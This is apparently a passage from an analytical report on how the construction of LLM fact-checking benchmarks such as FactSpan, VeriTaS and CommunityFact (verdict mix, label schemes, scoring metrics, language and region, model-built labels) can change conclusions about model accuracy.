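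For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Because the questions stayed the same, any change in the answers must come from the chatbots or the web. The daily repetition also shows how much a single run can mislead. But Full Fact has published the questions with its model answers, and companies do react to such reports. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that its search summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. A fixed set of public questions can therefore go out of date within weeks, as soon as a company corrects those particular answers.

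## How construction changes the conclusions

On FactSpan, most models did better on claims from after their knowledge cutoff, but on VeriTaS every model did worse. This disagreement may come from the benchmarks rather than the models, because the choice of claims, labels and scoring rule can produce opposite results on its own. That choice also affects which model ranks first and how large the performance gap between languages looks.

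### Does accuracy fall after the cutoff?

Other studies also disagree about whether models do worse on newer claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a benchmark of English claims with images, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on the newest ones. DeVerna et al. found that performance on PolitiFact claims was largely stable from year to year, and that retrieving information mattered far more than the date of the claim. He et al. cite two more studies, one that found no abrupt drop and one that found a drop only for true claims.

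A model's accuracy can rise just because the mix of verdicts changes. Suppose a model answers "false" 85% of the time, whatever the claim says. If 70% of the claims are false, its accuracy is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64%. If 90% are false, its accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on FactSpan rose by almost the same amount, from 66.05% before its cutoff to 79.75% after. A change in the mix is only a possible explanation for that rise, because *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* doesn't give the share of false claims in each period.

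*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, by Fontana, Corso and colleagues, is the study that found a drop only for true claims, and its mix of verdicts is known. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral models on English claims, with 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. For 2024 they could find only 30 true claims, which they combined with 470 false ones. The models' F1 score for true claims was lower in 2024 than in earlier years, and their F1 score for false claims was higher.

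A model whose ability hadn't changed would show the same pattern. The table gives the scores of an imaginary model that recognises 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones in both periods.

| | 2013–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims / false claims | 275 / 275 | 30 / 470 |
| F1 for "true" | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| F1 for "false" | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In 2024 this model would correctly label 24 of the 30 true claims as true, but it would also label 94 false claims as true, so only a fifth of its "true" labels would be right. Fontana and colleagues mention the dataset's composition as one possible cause of the change. Comparing recall (the share of true claims labelled true) across the two periods would be a much better test, because recall doesn't depend on the number of false claims.

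*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* found no abrupt drop in accuracy after the models' training cutoff. Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, with 500 claims for each of the six ratings, and accuracy tended to be higher on later claims. But they balanced the ratings over the whole period and don't report the balance within each year. When they grouped the ratings into true and false, GPT-3.5 without search was right on 92% of the claims rated "Pants on Fire" (PolitiFact's lowest rating) and 36% of those rated half true. If "Pants on Fire" claims were more common in the later years of the sample, that alone would have raised accuracy. The main curves also average accuracy over a rolling year, which would blur a sudden drop, and the data end at most 16 months after the cutoff.

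VeriTaS has equal numbers of true and false claims in every quarter, so its result deserves the most weight. Without search, all eight models made larger errors on true claims than on false ones in the newest quarter, so a collection of mostly false claims could hide a decline. The last column of the table reweights the errors that Rothermel and colleagues report for four of these models to estimate the models' scores if 95% of the claims were false.

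| Model, without search | MSE, true claims | MSE, false claims | MSE, equal mix | MSE, 95% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.453 | 0.349 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.632 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.636 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.701 | 0.287 |

With 95% false claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro would come close to the 0.10 that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable, on claims it could not have seen in training. It makes few errors on false claims, and its much larger errors on true claims would carry only a twentieth of the weight. The FactSpan and VeriTaS results may therefore be compatible. Models could become worse at telling true from false after their cutoff and still score higher on a collection in which "false" is nearly always the right answer. (Most of the true claims in VeriTaS are corrected rumours, which may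 still sound like rumours, so the models' bias against natural true claims could be smaller.)

He and colleagues took their contaminated and uncontaminated claims from the same three months, which avoids comparing different periods. But they report the mix of verdicts only for the uncontaminated claims, so a difference in the mix between the two groups could still explain part of the gap they found.

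### Which model is best?

Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest mean squared error on the newest VeriTaS quarter, at 0.453 compared with 0.632 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini has higher three-way accuracy, at 81.4% compared with 62.2% for Claude.

Three-way accuracy sorts the scores into acceptable, unacceptable and undecided, and scores from −1/3 to 1/3 count as undecided. A cautious answer to a clearly true claim is therefore simply wrong, exactly like a reversed verdict. Under MSE, an undecided answer of 0 costs 1 and a complete reversal costs 4. Two imaginary models, each judging 100 claims, come close to the real results:

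| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 81 | 62 |
| Undecided (score 0) | 4 | 35 |
| Reversed | 15 | 3 |
| Three-way accuracy | 81% | 62% |
| MSE | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Claude's other results fit this explanation. Its score exactly matched the reference on the seven-step scale for only 30.1% of the claims, against 60.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini also had the lower mean absolute error (0.409 against 0.471), a measure in which a reversal counts only twice as much as an undecided answer.

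With the numbers in the table, the cautious model is the better choice if a reversed verdict does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an undecided answer. That is probably true for a chatbot that answers the public directly. It may not be for a tool that sorts claims for human checkers, since they will catch the reversals and every undecided answer gives them more work. The disagreement mostly disappears when the models can search, with Claude at 89.6% and Gemini at 90.5%, although Claude's MSE is still clearly lower.

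The mix of verdicts can change the models' ranking even if the metric stays the same. Claude ranks first by MSE when half the claims are false, but Gemini 3 Flash would overtake it if more than about 76% were false. At 95%, Claude would fall to sixth of the eight models. In most collections of fact-checks, well over 76% of the claims are false.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank models differently. On the 154 claims that He and colleagues found uncontaminated for all six models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first by macro-F1 but fourth by accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash came first by accuracy and fourth by macro-F1. Only 19 of these claims (12%) are true, but the F1 score for true claims makes up a third of macro-F1.

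#### The number of labels

The choice of labels can determine whether search improves accuracy. The table shows averages of the accuracy figures that Quelle and Bovet give for the six PolitiFact ratings, first with the ratings grouped into true and false, then with only the exact rating counted as correct.

| Model | True or false | True or false, with search | Exact rating | Exact rating, with search |
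|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.5% | 73.3% | 24.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 78.2% | 36.7% | 34.4% |

Search made GPT-4 slightly better at telling true from false but slightly worse at predicting the exact rating. One possible reason is that web pages can show that a claim is wrong without showing whether PolitiFact would call it "false" or "Pants on Fire". (Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact's own pages from the results.)

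Studies also differ in how they group ratings into true and false. Quelle and Bovet count "half true" as true, whereas FactSpan counts partly true claims as false, and Fontana and colleagues do the same with claims that mix true and false content. A model that labels all such claims false would lose points in the first study and gain them in the other two.

### How large is the language gap?

The translation tests by Quelle and Bovet allow three estimates of how far GPT-3.5's results in each language lag behind its English results. The table shows the F1 score for native English claims minus the score for the other language, so a negative number means GPT-3.5 scored higher for the other language.

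| Language | Original claims | Translated into English | Original claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Persian | 32 | −3 | 23 |
| Italian | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Spanish | 19 | 11 | 25 |
| Indonesian | −11 | −19 | −2 |

Translation removes almost the whole gap for Telugu, so the main problem was apparently how GPT-3.5 handled Telugu text. It changes very little for Italian, so most of that gap probably comes from the claims or their labels. Spanish falls in between. A paper that reported only the first column would show nearly the same language gap for Italian and Spanish, though the causes seem quite different.

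GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the sizes of these gaps no longer matter much, but comparing native claims is still a problem. Quelle and Bovet warn that some fact-checkers focus on local issues, others cover anything that goes viral, and some mostly debunk old rumours. Any of these habits can make one language's claims easier to check than another's.

CommunityFact offers a clear example with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash with search had almost the same macro-F1 on political claims in English (82.4) and Japanese (82.3), but on financial claims it scored 75.9 in English and 92.4 in Japanese. The model's general command of Japanese can't explain both results. The mix of verdicts can't either, because 62% to 64% of the claims in each of the four groups are true, according to Singh and colleagues' counts. The Japanese finance claims were probably easier, or easier to check online. There are only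 127 of them, so chance may explain a little of the difference.

#### Search can widen a gap

When a model can search, the language gap also reflects what the web contains. In some tests, evidence has nearly closed the gap, as with the Telugu claims above. On politics in CommunityFact, however, search helped most in English for all three models that could use it. Grok-4.3 gained 18 points over reasoning alone in English and 10 to 13 in the other languages. Without search, it did better in French, Japanese and Portuguese than in English, but with search only Japanese stayed ahead. On finance, all three models gained most in Japanese.

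The VeriTaS results are also mixed: search increased GPT-5.2's advantage in English from 0.03 to 0.13 in MSE, but reduced Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.04 to 0.01. This suggests that the effect depends on how a model searches as well as on which pages exist. A newsroom choosing a tool may want to know the combined effect, but a researcher measuring language ability should give the model the same evidence in every language.

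#### Separating language from region

The most direct way to separate the effects of language and region is a crossed design, which uses claims about two regions and presents each claim in two languages. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| | In English | In Hindi | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the United States | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Claims about India | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
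| Effect of region | 15 points | 9 points | |

A native benchmark would contain only American claims in English and Indian claims in Hindi, and would show a gap of 19 points. In the full table, this gap is the sum of an average language effect of 7 points and an average region effect of 12. In this example, improving the model's Hindi would help less than improving its knowledge of India.

The language effect is also smaller for the Indian claims. The model might have learned some facts about India mainly from Hindi sources, so asking in Hindi hurts its performance less. But translation could produce the same pattern if the Indian claims were originally written in Hindi and the American ones were translated into it. To tell these explanations apart, the builders should collect claims about each region in both languages, translate them in both directions, and have native speakers check the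 translations.

Estimates of the language effect are more reliable than estimates of the region effect because models check the same claims in each language. Measuring the region effect requires different claims, so the builders need to match the two sets by verdict, date and topic. Even then, the claims about one region may be harder. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Chikkala and colleagues gave models the same Indian claims in English and Telugu, while Mirza and colleagues used English claims about six regions. Neither study alone can show whether the effect of language depends on the region.

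### Do models have an advantage on tests they helped build?

Language models now filter, write and label many benchmark claims, and researchers often test the same models on those benchmarks. A model might do well because it recognises its own phrasing or repeats its own labelling mistakes.

Filtering can matter even when people supplied the claims and verdicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 filtered the claims for FactSpan. They were prompted to use their existing knowledge to understand claims in other languages, so they may have discarded claims in languages they handle poorly. That would make the remaining claims easier for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o than for the Llama and Mixtral models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the highest accuracy when they gave a verdict, but they may simply have been better at the task. Saju and colleagues don't report the filter's error rates by language.

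He et al. used GPT-4o mini to extract evidence for their contamination test, and it was also one of the six models they tested. As a check, they repeated the extraction for three other models with GPT-5 nano and described the scores as consistent. The averages stayed within about 2.4 points, but the order changed. Qwen 3.5 had the highest contamination score on all three similarity measures when GPT-4o mini extracted the evidence, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest when GPT-5 nano did, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Their conclusion that Qwen is the most contaminated model therefore depends on which model extracts the evidence.

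GPT-5.5 wrote the claims and assigned the labels in CommunityFact, and Singh and colleagues' annotators disagreed with 9.7% of the labels they checked. A model that labeled such claims as GPT-5.5 did could score almost 10 points higher in accuracy than one that agreed with the annotators. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, had the lowest score of the three models with search, but it is much smaller than GPT-5.5, so its result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would do.

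The evidence from VeriTaS is more reassuring. Its panel of labelling models agreed with people on 97.5% of the claims in the validation sample, so a tested model has much less to gain from sharing the panel's mistakes. Rothermel and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick's labels were the closest to the human scores of any single panel member's. Yet it had the largest error of all eight models on the newest quarter, with or without search. Labelling a claim from a fact-checking article is apparently a very different task from judging it without one. With search, Qwen 3.5 had a smaller error than both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although those two were used to build the benchmark and Qwen was not.

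These comparisons can't rule out a small advantage for models judging claims written by their own family, because the models also differ in general ability. Rothermel and colleagues could test this better with the 689 claims they already have in two versions, one written mostly by GPT models and one by Gemini models. The panel gave nearly identical verdicts on the two versions, which shows that the labels are stable but not whether a model finds its own wording easier to judge. Running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both versions would test that, since any general difference in ability would affect both versions equally. If each model did better on the version from its own family, the difference would measure the advantage.
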